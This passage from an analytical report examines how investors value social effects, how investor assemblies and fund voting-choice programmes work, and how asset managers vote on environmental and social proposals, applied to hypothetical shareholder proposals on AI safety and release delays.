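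In an experiment that stated the effect in dollars, people's bids did vary with its size. Bonnefon, Landier and colleagues (2025), in *The moral preferences of investors*, recruited 448 people online, of whom 369 passed a quiz on the rules, and had them bid real money for shares in three invented companies. One company gave part of its profit to charity, another took money from a charity fund and gave it to shareholders, and the third did neither. The amounts were only 10 to 50 cents, but multiplying the stakes by five in another round made no difference. Judging by the bids, people valued each dollar given to charity, or taken from it, at about 61 cents.

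But bidders offered about the same amount whether or not their own purchase affected the charity. In one version of the experiment, the charity gained or lost the money whoever owned the share, and in another, only if the bidder bought it. The similar bids suggest that people wanted to own a decent company and gave little weight to what their purchase changed. This conflicts with Hart and Zingales's assumption that investors will pay full price for shares in a dirty company.

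In some experiments, people were not willing to pay for good effects. Heeb and colleagues describe an investment game by Humphrey, Kogan, Sagi and Starks in which people put less money into options that cost a charity money, but no more into options that earned money for it. A question about delaying AI might therefore get more support if it describes the delay as avoiding harm rather than doing good, although Bonnefon and colleagues found no such asymmetry.

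### A small chance of a very large harm

Insensitivity to size is a serious problem for any survey about AI, because the case for many safety measures rests on multiplying a small probability by an enormous loss. Suppose each investor would give up €45 for a safety measure, whatever it achieves. If the measure lowers the chance of a catastrophe by one in 1,000, the payment implies that each investor would give €45,000 to prevent a certain catastrophe. If it lowers the chance by one in 10,000, the same payment implies €450,000. Someone could use this survey to defend almost any amount of spending on safety, because the answers do not depend on how much safety the money buys.

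Heeb and colleagues varied the size of a benefit, not the probability of a harm, so applying their result to probabilities of harm goes beyond their evidence. Still, people seem unlikely to be more sensitive to the difference between two tiny probabilities than to the difference between half a tonne and five tonnes, which the researchers had expressed in terms of trees and air travel.

The results of Bonnefon and colleagues suggest stating the benefit in money. In the previous section's example, a one-in-100,000 cut in a saver's risk of dying was worth $100, which investors could compare directly with the cost to their shares. But somebody has to estimate the reduction in risk, and experts disagree widely about the risks from AI. If investors respond in proportion to the estimate they are given, their answers will largely reflect that estimate.

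Investors' insensitivity to impact also gives companies a reason to choose cheap measures. Heeb and colleagues warn that fund managers can profit from products that make investors feel good but achieve little. An AI company could similarly benefit from publishing a safety policy if its shareholders valued that as much as a costly delay.

A preference for owning a decent company matters most when rivals would do the damage anyway. Unlike the shareholders in Hart and Zingales's model, an investor like those in the bidding experiment might vote to delay a release just to avoid owning a company that takes the risk, even if a competitor would release a similar AI model a month later. The delay could cost shareholders money without protecting anyone. A useful survey question would therefore have to specify what rivals are expected to do, what the delay costs and how much it lowers the risk.

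### An assembly drawn by lot

Few investors would study such a question carefully. Someone with an index fund owns shares in about 500 companies and has almost no chance of deciding any vote, so it makes sense for them to stay uninformed, which economists call rational apathy. In *How to Implement Shareholder Democracy*, Hart, Landemore and Zingales (2026) propose paying a small group to learn on everyone's behalf. A large index fund would choose 150 of its investors by lot each year, and this investor assembly would write guidelines for the fund's votes on environmental, social and political questions.

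Each investor would get lottery tickets in proportion to the money they have in the fund, but no one could be drawn twice, and everyone in the assembly would have one vote. If someone declined to take part, the organisers would draw a similar person instead. Members would first meet for a weekend in groups of ten, with facilitators to make sure everyone got to speak, and choose at least two topics. A committee of members would then pick the experts and the briefing material. After a month of study, the assembly would meet for a second weekend to debate and agree on its guidelines. The fund could overrule the guidelines at first but would have to explain why in detail. Investors who disliked the result could opt out and direct their own votes.

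Hart and colleagues would require 60% support for a guideline, to reduce the risk that a minority view wins by chance. With a simple majority, a position held by 49% of the fund's investors would win more than a third of the time in a random group of 150. With a 60% threshold, it would almost never win. They deliberately ignore the large opposite risk, that a majority view fails. If 55% of investors favoured a slower release of AI models, a random group of 150 would reach 60% support only about one time in ten. The threshold therefore protects the fund's existing policy, whatever it is.

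Cost is not a serious obstacle to holding an assembly. Hart and colleagues estimate that two weekends in person would cost about $1.1 million. Spread across the $1.2 trillion in Vanguard funds that follow the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, that is about 92 cents a year for each $1 million invested.

One of their example guidelines is to cut carbon emissions as long as this costs no more than $100 a tonne. A fund could apply that rule to hundreds of companies. AI risk has no comparable unit, so an assembly would probably have to settle for something vaguer, such as supporting delays when a company cannot show that its model is secure. This would leave the fund manager with much more discretion.

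### The Dutch trial

Pensioenfonds Detailhandel has tried something close to this. *Investor Democracy* (Bauer, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes an assembly in which 49 of the fund's members met for three days in early 2024. On the first day they learned how pension funds and sustainable investing work. On the second they heard speakers on topics they had chosen, and on the third they wrote recommendations and voted on them. Forty-three of them completed surveys both before and after the assembly.

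| Share of members who | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| wanted more sustainable investing | 23.8% | 62.8% |
| had no opinion on how much the fund should do | 66.7% | 16.3% |
| would accept a lower pension for it | 55.8% | 53.5% |
| – on principle, whatever the effect | 34.9% | 9.3% |
| – because of its effect on the world | 20.9% | 44.2% |
| expected it to do more good than ordinary investing | 56.1% | 90.7% |

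Three days of discussion barely changed how many members would give up money, but it did change their reasons. Members who learned the most were the most likely to start caring about effects. This is encouraging for AI, because a person who thinks about effects will want to know whether a delay lowers the risk. But the survey did not test whether members would pay more for a larger effect, so the problem that Heeb and colleagues found could remain.

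The assembly made 49 recommendations. One was to put 10% of the fund's money into impact investing, which here meant lending to private firms for projects with a social or environmental purpose. It passed with 52.4% of the vote and would have failed under the 60% rule that Hart and colleagues propose. The fund's board accepted several other recommendations outright but thought this one needed wider support, because it could lower everyone's pension. The board reduced the proposed share to between 2% and 5%, compared with the current 1%. It put the question to all members in 2025 and promised to carry out the most popular answer.

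A total of 13,619 members took part. Expansion won with 47.9%, against 38.6% for keeping the current level and 15.6% for stopping, excluding people without an opinion. (The published shares add up to slightly more than 100%.) Combining a small informed group with a binding vote by everyone addresses the objection that 49 people have no right to decide for a million. It also takes longer, and a decision about an AI release may not be able to wait a year.

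NEST, a British workplace pension fund with £60 billion, has announced a similar Member Assembly, according to the pensions news outlet IPE. In Norway, seven non-profit organisations held an assembly in 2025 on how to use the country's oil fund, though its 56 members took part as citizens. In 2023 Meta gathered 1,545 people from four countries to discuss how generative AI should interact with users, but they represented the general public, not Meta's shareholders.

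### Wording, stakes and recruitment

The Dutch trial may show how much wording changes answers. In a survey at the end of the third day, 85% of members said the fund should expand impact investing rather than keep it the same or reduce it. The assembly's formal recommendation of 10% got 52.4%. Bauer, Cooper and colleagues think the survey's vaguer question may explain the higher figure. Shareholders asked whether AI companies should be more careful could likewise show far more support than shareholders asked about a six-week delay at a stated cost.

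How much people could lose matters, as well as whether the decision is real. In the 2025 vote, the fund told members that investing 5% of its assets this way corresponded to about €15 of each person's monthly contributions. The fund would still invest that money, so members risked only a somewhat lower return on a small part of their pension. A majority might accept this and still refuse a delay that cost them a tenth of their savings. Bauer, Ruof and Smeets varied the default answer, which members gave if they did nothing, and the results did not change.

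Recruitment is harder. The fund invited 20,000 randomly chosen members to the assembly and offered €360, travel costs and childcare, but only 154 expressed interest, fewer than one in a hundred. The organisers chose 53 of them to match the membership on characteristics including age, income, gender and whether they put the environment or the economy first, but could not correct for whatever made the 154 willing to spend three days on pensions. At a London Business School discussion of investor assemblies, critics worried that people with strong views would dominate and busy single parents would stay away. Landemore replied that random selection and proper pay reduce this problem, according to the Wheeler Institute's *Democratising Corporate Governance*, though the Dutch figures suggest that these measures do not remove it.

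Larger samples have the same weakness. The two surveys by Bauer, Ruof and Smeets had response rates of 6.7% and 6.3%, although respondents' political views were close to the last national election results. The investors in the carbon experiment were mostly older, wealthier men, and the researchers left out six people who did not think climate change was a serious problem. An AI survey that left out people who doubted the danger would measure only the views of people who were already concerned.

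### Who briefs the assembly

People who know little about a subject depend on whoever explains it to them, so a researcher who chose the speakers, or a fund manager who chose the question, could steer the assembly without lying. Hart and colleagues propose that the members set the agenda and choose the experts themselves, and that they remain anonymous so that outsiders cannot lobby or bribe them. They add that existing advisers are no more impartial, since research has shown that consulting contracts influence proxy advisers' recommendations. They also point to the French climate convention, whose members rejected a carbon tax although economists argued for it and President Macron favoured it.

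The organisers of the Dutch trial took similar precautions. An academic board helped choose the speakers, members picked the topics, and independent moderators ran the discussions. The speakers emphasised that sustainable investing could cost money, and members did not become more optimistic about returns. Some recommendations put pensions first, for example by asking the fund to spread its investments widely.

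There are still reasons to suspect some steering. The assembly was asked "What should we focus on in responsible investing?", which assumes the fund should invest responsibly. The second-day speakers included people from Follow This, a group that files climate proposals at oil companies, the Netherlands Advisory Board on Impact Investing and the UN-backed Principles for Responsible Investment. Others came from a bank, asset managers and the pension industry's federation. After three days, nobody in the assembly wanted to reduce sustainable investing. In the wider membership, 15.6% wanted to stop impact investing altogether, though that was a narrower question. Bauer, Cooper and colleagues see the agreement within the assembly as a sign that discussion reduces political division. A one-sided briefing would also produce such agreement, and comparing the same people before and after cannot show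 which was the cause.

The 2025 vote is a better test because the researchers randomised what members saw before voting. They told 30% what the assembly had recommended and how it had deliberated. Another 30% saw the same recommendation presented as the view of fellow members, with no mention of the deliberation, and the other 40% saw neither message. Compared with that last group, support for expansion was 8.6 percentage points higher in the first group and 7.6 points higher in the second. The one-point difference could be due to chance, so voters seem to have followed their peers without giving much weight to how well informed those peers were.

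If the published result counts all three groups, the messages added about five points to the vote for expansion, and expansion won by about nine. If everyone they persuaded would otherwise have voted to keep the current level, the two options would have been roughly tied without the messages. The people who brief a small assembly can therefore influence a much larger vote.

An assembly on AI would be easier to steer than one on pensions. Economists have studied the returns on sustainable investments for years, and a pensions assembly can hear from researchers who have no stake in the answer. But much of the evidence about whether an unreleased AI model is dangerous, or how well a company protects it from theft, belongs to the company. Even if members chose their own experts, they would depend on the developer for these facts, and experts without access to the model could disagree about almost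 everything else.

A fund could test how much the briefing affects an assembly's recommendation by drawing two assemblies from the same investors and asking them the same question, with different people briefing each. If one assembly recommended delaying a release and the other did not, the fund would have reason to think the briefing had decided the answer, and no good reason to treat either recommendation as what its investors want.

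## Fund voting programmes: what investors did when given a choice

Voting choice takes a saver about a minute, compared with weeks for members of an investor assembly. Vanguard, BlackRock and State Street all offer voting choice, and Vanguard has published four years of results showing how many savers use it and what they pick.

### From one saver to a fund's vote

Savers with a Vanguard account pick a policy online or in the app. Those who hold a Vanguard fund through another broker can use ProxyVote.com, a site that belongs to the voting-services company Broadridge. If Broadridge has no record of what they own, their choice may have no effect. For everyone else, Vanguard's *Proxy Voting Pilot* (2025), a filing with the SEC, describes how the choice becomes part of a vote:

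1. Vanguard checks what percentage of the fund each saver owned on the record date of the company's meeting.
2. It adds up the holdings of everyone who picked the same policy.
3. It applies each policy's percentage to the company shares that the fund can vote, leaving out any that the fund has lent to other investors.
4. It votes each block of shares as the chosen policy directs, and the rest under the fund's own policy.

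Suppose a fund owns 1,000,000 shares in an AI company and has lent out 50,000. If savers who picked the ESG policy own 0.4% of the fund, it casts 3,800 of its remaining 950,000 votes under that policy. The fund may therefore vote both for and against the same item. If the fund is worth $100 billion, a saver with $10,000 in it accounts for about a tenth of one vote.

The 2025 terms let Vanguard leave a meeting out of the programme in rare cases, if it decided that voting all the fund's shares the same way would serve the fund better. A fight for control of an AI company might be such a case, though that is also when savers would most want a say.

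In both BlackRock's and State Street's programmes, proxy advisers write the voting policies, clients opt in, and the manager votes on behalf of those who don't (Brav, Li and colleagues, 2026, *The Proxy Voting Choice Revolution*).

### Who writes the menu

The fund manager chooses which policies to offer. BlackRock offers 16, from the advisers ISS, Glass Lewis and Egan-Jones, and Vanguard offers five. One of Vanguard's follows the recommendations of each company's board, and another, the mirror policy, copies other shareholders' votes. Glass Lewis writes the ESG policy and Egan-Jones writes one called "wealth-focused". The fifth is the fund's own policy, which its trustees adopt and which also applies to savers who don't choose one. Since January 2026 two separate Vanguard stewardship teams have each applied their own version of it, so the default depends on which team votes for the fund.

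Each policy an investor can choose covers votes on many different issues. In spring 2025 the policies decided votes on nearly 14,000 ballot items at 1,300 company meetings. Someone who picks the ESG policy out of concern for the climate also votes against auditors who have served a company for 20 years or more.

The advisers also keep a lot of discretion. Brav and colleagues found 1,014 director elections in which Glass Lewis's ESG policy and its standard policy led to different votes. The written ESG guidelines explained 664 of those ESG votes. The other 350 were votes against directors with no visible basis in the guidelines that savers had chosen. Advisers receive a flat fee however many savers pick their policy, so they have little financial reason to make it fit those savers better.

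### A sixfold rise that changed little

Vanguard (2026) announced in September that participation had grown more than sixfold in a year, to 507,000 investors. The number of eligible investors had grown almost as fast. In the table, the figures for 2023 to 2025 come from Vanguard (2025), and the percentages are calculated from the totals.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eligible investors | 400,000 | 2 million | 4 million | 22 million |
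| Participants | 6,800 | 40,000 | 82,000 | 507,000 |
| Share of people | 1.7% | 2.0% | 2.1% | 2.3% |
| Eligible assets | $35bn | $147bn | $264bn | about $4tn |
| Participating assets | $0.63bn | $2bn | $9bn | $151bn |
| Share of assets | 1.8% | 1.4% | 3.4% | 3.8% |

The 2024 asset figures are uncertain, because the same report elsewhere gives $3 billion out of $132 billion, or 2.3%. The share of people taking part has stayed close to 2%.

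The number of eligible savers jumped because Vanguard added funds to the programme. In February 2026 it added 17 more, including one that holds only information technology companies. Vanguard (2026) reported that this raised eligible assets to $3.6 trillion, more than 55% of its US-based equity index assets. Rising share prices may explain some of the later growth to about $4 trillion. In 2027 the company plans to include all its US equity index funds, which hold about $8 trillion.

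Participating assets rose from about $110,000 per participant in 2025 to almost $300,000 in 2026, probably partly because of large institutions. Vanguard credited the growth early in the year mainly to sponsors of workplace retirement plans and to state education savings plans. Nearly 80 sponsors now take part on behalf of more than a million workers, so Vanguard's total of 507,000 participants can't include each worker individually. A sponsor's choice of policy determines how the plan's share is voted, but it doesn't show what the workers would have picked.

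For 2025, Vanguard reported 9% participation among investors who held its funds directly, measured by assets rather than people (about $6 billion out of $63 billion). Outside Vanguard's own accounts, investors holding roughly $3 billion out of $201 billion took part, or 1.5%. Direct clients can choose a policy where they already manage their savings, whereas other savers had to respond to an invitation. The simpler process may have raised participation, or people who open an account with Vanguard may be more interested to begin with.

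### Counting money and counting people

Vanguard said in 2025 that no more than 35% of participating shareholders had picked any one policy, but the notes under its tables show that this figure is a share of assets. The percentages below are also shares of assets, and cover only shareholders who actively chose a policy.

| Policy | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the company's board | 17% | 30% | 24% | 38% |
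| Egan-Jones wealth-focused | – | – | 23% | 22% |
| Glass Lewis ESG | 45% | 24% | 18% | 12% |
| The fund's own policy | 36% | 43% | 35% | 28% |
| Mirror | – | – | 1% | 1% |
| Do not vote | 2% | 2% | – | – |

Much of the ESG policy's fall from 45% to 12% probably reflects who joined the programme rather than a loss of concern about social issues. One of the three funds in the 2023 trial was an ESG fund. *Vanguard Finds Younger Investors Choose ESG Voting Policy at Twice the Rate* (Segal, 2026) reports that 73% of that fund's investors chose the ESG policy in 2023 and 78% in 2026. The funds that joined later attracted different people. Vanguard has not published figures that follow the same investors from year to year, so some investors may also have changed their minds.

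Preferences differ most by age, sex and wealth. Among Vanguard's direct clients in 2025, people under 45 put 42% of their participating money behind the ESG policy, and those aged 45 or over put 17%. Women put 28% behind it and men 16%, while men put 26% behind the wealth-focused policy and women 14%. The pattern was similar in 2026, with 39% for the ESG policy among investors under 30 and 16% among those aged 62 to 80. Segal describes the 2026 figures as shares of investors, but they are probably shares of money, like the 2025 figures, since Vanguard's notes describe its policy percentages as asset-weighted.

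When choices are weighted by money, investors under 45 have little effect on the total. The ESG policy's share was 18% among all direct clients and 17% among those aged 45 and over, so people under 45 can have held only a few percent of the participating money.

The table below uses an example to show the effect of wealth. Its middle columns give the policy shares that Vanguard published for its direct clients in 2025, grouped by how much they had invested with the company. The last two columns describe an invented group of 100 participants.

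| Invested with Vanguard | ESG policy | Wealth-focused policy | People (invented) | Average savings (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under $100,000 | 40% | 8% | 40 | $40,000 |
| $100,000 to $500,000 | 35% | 10% | 30 | $250,000 |
| $500,000 to $1 million | 30% | 11% | 10 | $750,000 |
| $1 million to $5 million | 22% | 17% | 15 | $2 million |
| Over $5 million | 13% | 30% | 5 | $10 million |

When choices are weighted by money, the ESG policy gets 19% in this group and the wealth-focused policy gets 23%, close to the real totals of 18% and 24%. If each person counts once, the ESG policy gets 33% and the wealth-focused policy 11%. The five richest people own just over half the money, which puts the wealth-focused policy ahead when choices are weighted by money. The example assumes that each policy's share of the people in a band equals its share of the band's money, and that all their savings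 are in participating funds. The true count by person could differ, and Vanguard could settle it by publishing how many people picked each policy.

The money-weighted result can be defended with the usual argument for one vote per share, which is that people with larger holdings have more to lose from a bad decision. But these tables don't show what most savers think about a social question. Wealthier savers also tend to be older, and because Vanguard reports age and wealth separately, the data cannot show whether age or wealth shapes the choice.

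### BlackRock's higher take-up

Brav and colleagues put participation in BlackRock's voting choice programme at $812 billion out of $3.65 trillion in assets, or 22%, almost six times Vanguard's share in 2026.

The two numbers cover different kinds of client. BlackRock opened its programme in 2022 to institutions such as pension funds, and only later to individual savers, so institutions probably account for most of the $812 billion. A pension fund has staff who decide how to vote, and one decision can cover billions of dollars. BlackRock's large clients clearly want control over their votes, but the 22% does not show that its individual savers are keener to have it than Vanguard's. A pension fund may also choose a policy that its members would not, just as an employer may when it picks one for its workers.

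### How the menu would treat an AI proposal

None of Vanguard's five options is about AI, so how each would vote on an AI proposal has to be inferred from its text and voting record. The table considers two hypothetical shareholder proposals at an AI company. One asks for a report on the risks of the company's systems, and the other asks the company to delay a release by six weeks for safety testing. The board recommends voting against both.

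| Policy | Report on AI risks | Six-week delay |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the company's board | Against | Against |
| Egan-Jones wealth-focused | Against | Against |
| Glass Lewis ESG | Probably for | Unclear |
| The fund's own policy | Probably against | Almost certainly against |
| Mirror | Splits as other shareholders do | Splits as other shareholders do |

The Egan-Jones policy is the most explicit. It opposes requests for reports on board oversight and for independent audits because an audit might reveal legal violations and provide "a roadmap for lawsuits". It also opposes requiring directors to have particular expertise, so it would probably oppose a board seat for an AI safety specialist. But it favours equal voting rights for all shares, so it might support a challenge to a founder's control.

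The Egan-Jones policy backed 37% of shareholder proposals at companies in Vanguard's Russell 1000 fund in spring 2025, compared with 63% for the ESG policy, 8% for the fund's own policy and 1% for the board-aligned one. Its support goes mainly to governance proposals. On environmental and social proposals, Brav and colleagues found almost no difference between Egan-Jones and Vanguard, because both routinely voted against them.

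A request for a report fits the ESG policy, which favours disclosure. That preference gives little guidance on whether to support a delay, which is an operational decision. Vanguard's stewardship teams are clear that a company's management and board should decide its strategy.

Some investors with purely financial reasons for caution have no suitable policy either. An index fund owner may gain from a delay that protects the other companies in the fund, but the wealth-focused policy excludes that gain because it counts only revenue "at the company receiving the proposal". Savers who want AI companies to move faster can choose either the board-aligned or the wealth-focused policy, since both would reject the delay.

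Picking a policy also gives a saver no influence over the private talks in which a fund manager presses companies to change. Vanguard's *ExxonMobil redomiciliation* (2026) notes that its stewardship teams do not represent the holdings of savers who picked another policy when they talk with companies. Someone worried about AI who switches to the ESG policy gains votes on public proposals but loses representation in talks that might matter more.

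A fund manager could add an AI policy. ISS already sells specialist policies for Catholic institutions and climate-focused investors. An AI policy would still need rules for every company in the fund and every kind of ballot item, even though its buyers might care about only a dozen companies. A simpler arrangement would let savers keep their current policy and add an instruction for AI proposals alone.

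### Would more participation change results?

So far the programme has changed very few votes. Brav and colleagues calculated that between July 2024 and June 2025, 98.2% of the assets in the eligible Vanguard funds were still voted under Vanguard's own policy, either because savers picked it or because they chose nothing. About 0.5% were voted under the ESG policy.

They also estimated how votes would have changed in 2025 if every investor in Vanguard's equity index funds had chosen a voting policy, in the same proportions as the people who did. The result would have been different in 14 of 132 close votes. Some shareholder proposals that Vanguard and management opposed would have passed, and some executive pay packages that both supported would have failed. But in 2024, two proposals to give Tesla shareholders more power over the board would have failed instead of passing. Wider participation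 would therefore help campaigners on proposals that Vanguard opposes and hurt them on proposals it supports.

The estimate depends heavily on the assumption that people who have not yet chosen would behave like those who have. Between 2025 and 2026, the board-aligned policy's share of participating assets rose from 24% to 38%, and the ESG policy's share fell from 18% to 12%. If the 2026 proportions held for everyone, fewer shareholder proposals would pass than in the original calculation, and an AI proposal supported only under the ESG policy would win about 12% of the fund's votes, plus a little from the mirror policy.

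### ExxonMobil's standing instructions

Some companies would like their small shareholders to vote by default as well. In September 2025 the SEC's staff told the oil company ExxonMobil that they would not object to a programme that lets individual shareholders give the company a standing instruction to vote their shares as its board recommends at every future meeting. Shareholders can exclude contested director elections and major deals, cancel at any time, or cast their own votes at a particular meeting.

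The programme is convenient for someone who trusts the board and would otherwise not vote. Unlike voting choice, it offers only one policy, written by the company seeking the votes. In May 2026 shareholders rejected a proposal to add more automatic voting options, according to Beecher Local's *ExxonMobil shareholders approve plan to redomicile to Texas* (2026).

ExxonMobil introduced its retail voting programme after a long dispute over who may influence the company. In 2021 the hedge fund Engine No. 1, which held 0.02% of the stock, won three of the twelve board seats with support from BlackRock, State Street and large pension funds. In 2024 the company sued over a shareholder proposal, according to Manifest's critical history, *ExxonMobil’s Retail Voting Programme, Texas Redomicile and the Architecture of Shareholder Disempowerment*. Grogan-Fenn (2026) wrote in *ExxonMobil* that by March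 2026 shareholder proposals had almost disappeared from the company's annual meetings.

An AI company could adopt the same arrangement. The votes of individual shareholders who signed up would then count against almost any safety proposal the board opposed, including proposals written after they signed up. An outsider could not tell from the result whether those shareholders trusted the board's judgement on safety or wanted to stop receiving voting papers.

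### What silence means

Surveys suggest more interest in voting choice than uptake does. About 98% of Vanguard's eligible savers have made no choice, but in Vanguard's own research 57% of investors said they were interested in taking part, and one in three said they would be willing to change firms to influence how their fund votes (Vanguard, 2025). These answers may overstate demand, because respondents did not have to act on them and Vanguard was promoting the programme.

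Not choosing a voting policy can be a sensible decision. In Malenko and Malenko's model, investors with moderate views do well to leave the vote to a manager who knows more. Some investors' behaviour fits this. Each year, investors holding between 28% and 43% of participating assets actively chose the fund's own policy. Savers who are content with that policy also have the least reason to log in, so there may be many more of them among those who made no choice.

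But people can only delegate a decision if they know it exists. Fewer than half of the investors in Vanguard's survey knew that fund managers vote on their behalf, and only 36% of those aged 44 or younger said they were familiar with proxy voting. Younger savers also make the choices that differ most from the fund's policy. Some investors must therefore have stayed silent because they didn't know about the votes, but the published data cannot show how many. An employer could find out by asking new members of its retirement plan to pick a policy when they join, with the fund's own policy among the options. If most of them picked it, there would be a much stronger case for treating silence as consent.

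Somebody has to decide what happens to the votes of investors who don't choose a policy. Brav and colleagues discuss two alternatives to leaving those votes with the fund manager. The fund could split them in proportion to the policies that participants picked, or copy other shareholders' votes. The INDEX Act, first introduced in the US Senate in 2022, would go further and largely bar index fund managers from voting without instructions.

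The table applies each rule to a request for a report on AI risks, using Vanguard's 2026 participation rate and policy shares. It assumes that the ESG policy is the only policy that supports the request and that 30% of the votes from shareholders outside the fund are in favour.

| Rule for savers who do not choose | Share of the fund's votes in favour |
|---|---|
| The manager votes (current rule) | 0.5% |
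| Split like the participants' choices | 12% |
| Copy other shareholders | 29% |
| No vote without instructions (INDEX Act) | 12% of the few votes cast |

The savers' preferences are the same in each row, but the fund's support rises from almost none to nearly a third because of a rule that most savers have never heard of.

At current participation rates, about 96% of the fund's votes would not be cast under the INDEX Act. This is very different from the mandatory voting that Malenko and Malenko studied, in which every investor votes. If index funds held 20% of an AI company and a founder held 15%, the founder's share of the votes cast would rise from 15% to almost 19%, assuming everyone else voted. The bill's supporters want to take power from the largest fund managers, but in this example some of it would pass to the founder, and savers who didn't vote would have no say.

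## Environmental and social votes, and the asset managers who cast them

Most savers never pick a voting policy, so the fund manager still decides how to cast almost all of an index fund's votes. Proposals about AI are too recent to show how managers behave over time. There is a longer record for environmental and social (E&S) proposals, such as requests that a company report its greenhouse-gas emissions or political donations. Vote counters usually put AI proposals in the same category.

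### From 37% to 10%

Several firms count these votes, and their averages differ by a few points because they cover different months and companies. The table uses only figures from Alliance Advisors, a firm that companies hire to help them win shareholder votes. The early figures come from two posts on a law firm's blog, Cooley PubCo (2021) and Cooley PubCo (2023), and the later ones from Alliance's reports, *2025 U.S. Proxy Season Review* (Westcott, 2025) and *2026 U.S. Proxy Season Review* (Westcott, 2026). "Conservative" proposals, often called anti-ESG, come from groups that object to companies' climate or diversity programmes. The last column shows how often the proxy adviser ISS recommended a vote in favour.

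| Year | Average support, all E&S proposals | Average without conservative proposals | Majority votes | Backed by ISS, without conservative proposals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37.2% | 39.5% | at least 34 | 72% |
| 2022 | 27.3% | – | at least 16 | 62% |
| 2023 | 18.2% | 21.4% | 7 | 50% |
| 2024 | 15.7% | 19.7% | 3 | 55% |
| 2025 (to June) | 11.1% | 14.8% | 5 | 13% |
| 2026 (to June) | 10% | 15.2% | 0 | 18% |

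The 2022 figure for majority votes counts only environmental proposals. The highest E&S vote of 2026 was 47.1%, for a request that the homebuilder NVR report its greenhouse-gas emissions.

Conservative proposals explain only a small part of the fall in support. They made up 37% of E&S submissions in 2026, up from 24% a year earlier, and *2026 U.S. Proxy Season in Focus* (Mishra, 2026) puts their average support at 1.6%. Between 2021 and 2026, average support fell by 27 percentage points with these proposals included and by 24 points without them. They matter more for the latest year, when average support fell slightly overall but rose for the other proposals.

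Other counts also show a small rise. Mishra, using ISS data, reports that support for pro-ESG proposals rose from 14.3% to 15.2%, and Morningstar's *6 Charts on Sustainability and Governance Proxy-Voting Trends in 2026* (2026) reports a rise from 16.8% to 18.0%. But Morningstar's 2026 average is based on fewer than 100 proposals, compared with more than 300 two years earlier, so a few popular proposals could have produced the increase.

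### Were the proposals weaker?

Companies and large fund managers usually blame the proposals for the fall in support. In November 2021 the SEC made it harder for companies to keep proposals on broad social issues off the ballot. The number of shareholder proposals of all kinds rose from 449 in 2021 to 616 in 2023, according to *Proxy Voting Insights* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), and more of them set out in detail what companies should do. In 2022, for example, many proposals on greenhouse-gas targets asked only for information about a company's plans, while in 2023 more of them asked for near-term and long-term targets that covered emissions by suppliers and customers. Average support for these proposals fell from 43.6% to 25.3%, according to Cooley PubCo.

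Weaker proposals probably don't fully explain the fall in support, because support fell much more at some managers than at others. *ESG Shareholder Resolutions* (Stewart and Meng, 2024) compared how managers voted on environmental and social proposals that won at least 30% support from shareholders independent of the company. BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, known as the Big Three, backed 60% of these proposals in 2022, 53% in 2023 and 25% in 2024. Over the same years, Amundi, Legal & General, Norges Bank and Northern Trust, which have a history of supporting such proposals, backed 92%, 92% and 87%.

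This comparison makes the gap look somewhat wider than it is. The Big Three hold just over a quarter of the independently owned shares in large US companies. If all three oppose a proposal, it needs about 40% of the remaining votes to reach the 30% threshold. Proposals that reach it without the Big Three are therefore the ones that other managers like most.

The Big Three also changed their votes at different times. *Key ESG Resolutions* (Stewart 2023) covers proposals with at least 40% independent support. Between 2022 and 2023, BlackRock's backing for these fell from 50% to 38% and Vanguard's from 23% to 8%, while State Street's rose from 59% to 66%. State Street's support for the wider group of proposals then fell from around 45% to 23% in 2024, and the company had not explained why when Stewart and Meng published their report. A general decline in the quality of proposals should have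 affected all three managers in the same year.

The 2025 votes are a second test of whether the wording of proposals explains the fall in support. In February of that year the SEC let companies exclude more proposals, and the number of E&S votes in Alliance's data fell from 382 to 219. Average support fell from 19.7% to 14.8%, though it should have risen if companies had removed mainly the weakest proposals. Support stopped falling in 2026, when there were fewer new topics and the requests were less demanding. So wording clearly matters and probably explains much of the fall up to 2023, but it doesn't explain the 2025 fall well.

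### Did savers change their minds?

No survey in this literature followed the same savers from 2021 to 2026, so the evidence about their preferences is indirect. One clue is that the share of participating investors in Vanguard's ESG fund who picked the ESG policy was slightly higher in 2026 than in 2023. These investors did not lose interest while support for E&S proposals was falling.

US sustainable funds, which are sold to people who care about environmental and social issues, have voted for a smaller share of proposals on social issues. Stewart (2026), in *Sustainability*, found that they backed 70% in 2023 and 58% in 2025, counting only proposals with at least 30% independent support and leaving out those on political spending. Some of these funds' customers may have changed their minds, but a change in the managers' policies seems more likely.

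Six large European managers, voting at the same US companies, backed about 91% of well-supported E&S proposals in 2025, much as in the previous five years, while support from six large US managers fell from 46% in 2021 to 18% in 2025 (Stewart 2025, *ESG Shareholder Resolutions*). European savers may want different things from American ones, which could explain a steady gap. But savers' preferences could explain the gap's growth only if American savers had turned sharply against these proposals within about three years.

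### How much the largest managers account for

A manager's size is a good guide to how it votes. The table shows average support in 2025 for shareholder proposals of every kind, including those on governance, at large and medium-sized US companies (Stewart 2026, *US Proxy-Voting Trends*).

| Who voted | Management's proposals | Shareholders' proposals |
|---|---|---|
| BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street | 98.7% | 7.5% |
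| Ten largest US managers, including those three | 97.5% | 12.4% |
| Next 40 US managers | about 95% | 28.8% |
| US sustainable funds | about 90% | 36.9% |
| Eight European managers | 91.9% | 46.7% |
| All shareholders | 95.6% | 19.7% |

The average among the 50 US managers was 25.2%, higher than the result for all shareholders, because a simple average gives a small firm the same weight as Vanguard. Counting managers therefore shows more support for a typical proposal than counting shares.

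The Big Three clearly hold down support, but it is less clear that they caused it to fall. Stewart (2023) examined E&S proposals with at least 30% independent support at the 100 largest US companies. It estimated that without the Big Three's votes, average support would have been 56% instead of 48% in 2022, and 49% instead of 40% in 2023. Support fell by eight points with their votes and by seven without them, so other shareholders were also becoming less willing to vote in favour.

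The Big Three had a greater effect on the number of proposals with at least 40% independent support. That number fell by about half in 2023, from 59 to 28. Without the Big Three's votes, it would have fallen by about a third, from 87 to 59.

Other large managers followed. The ten biggest US firms made most of their cuts in 2024 and the next ten in 2025. This order is consistent with smaller firms copying larger ones, or with political pressure reaching the most visible firms first.

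### Political pressure

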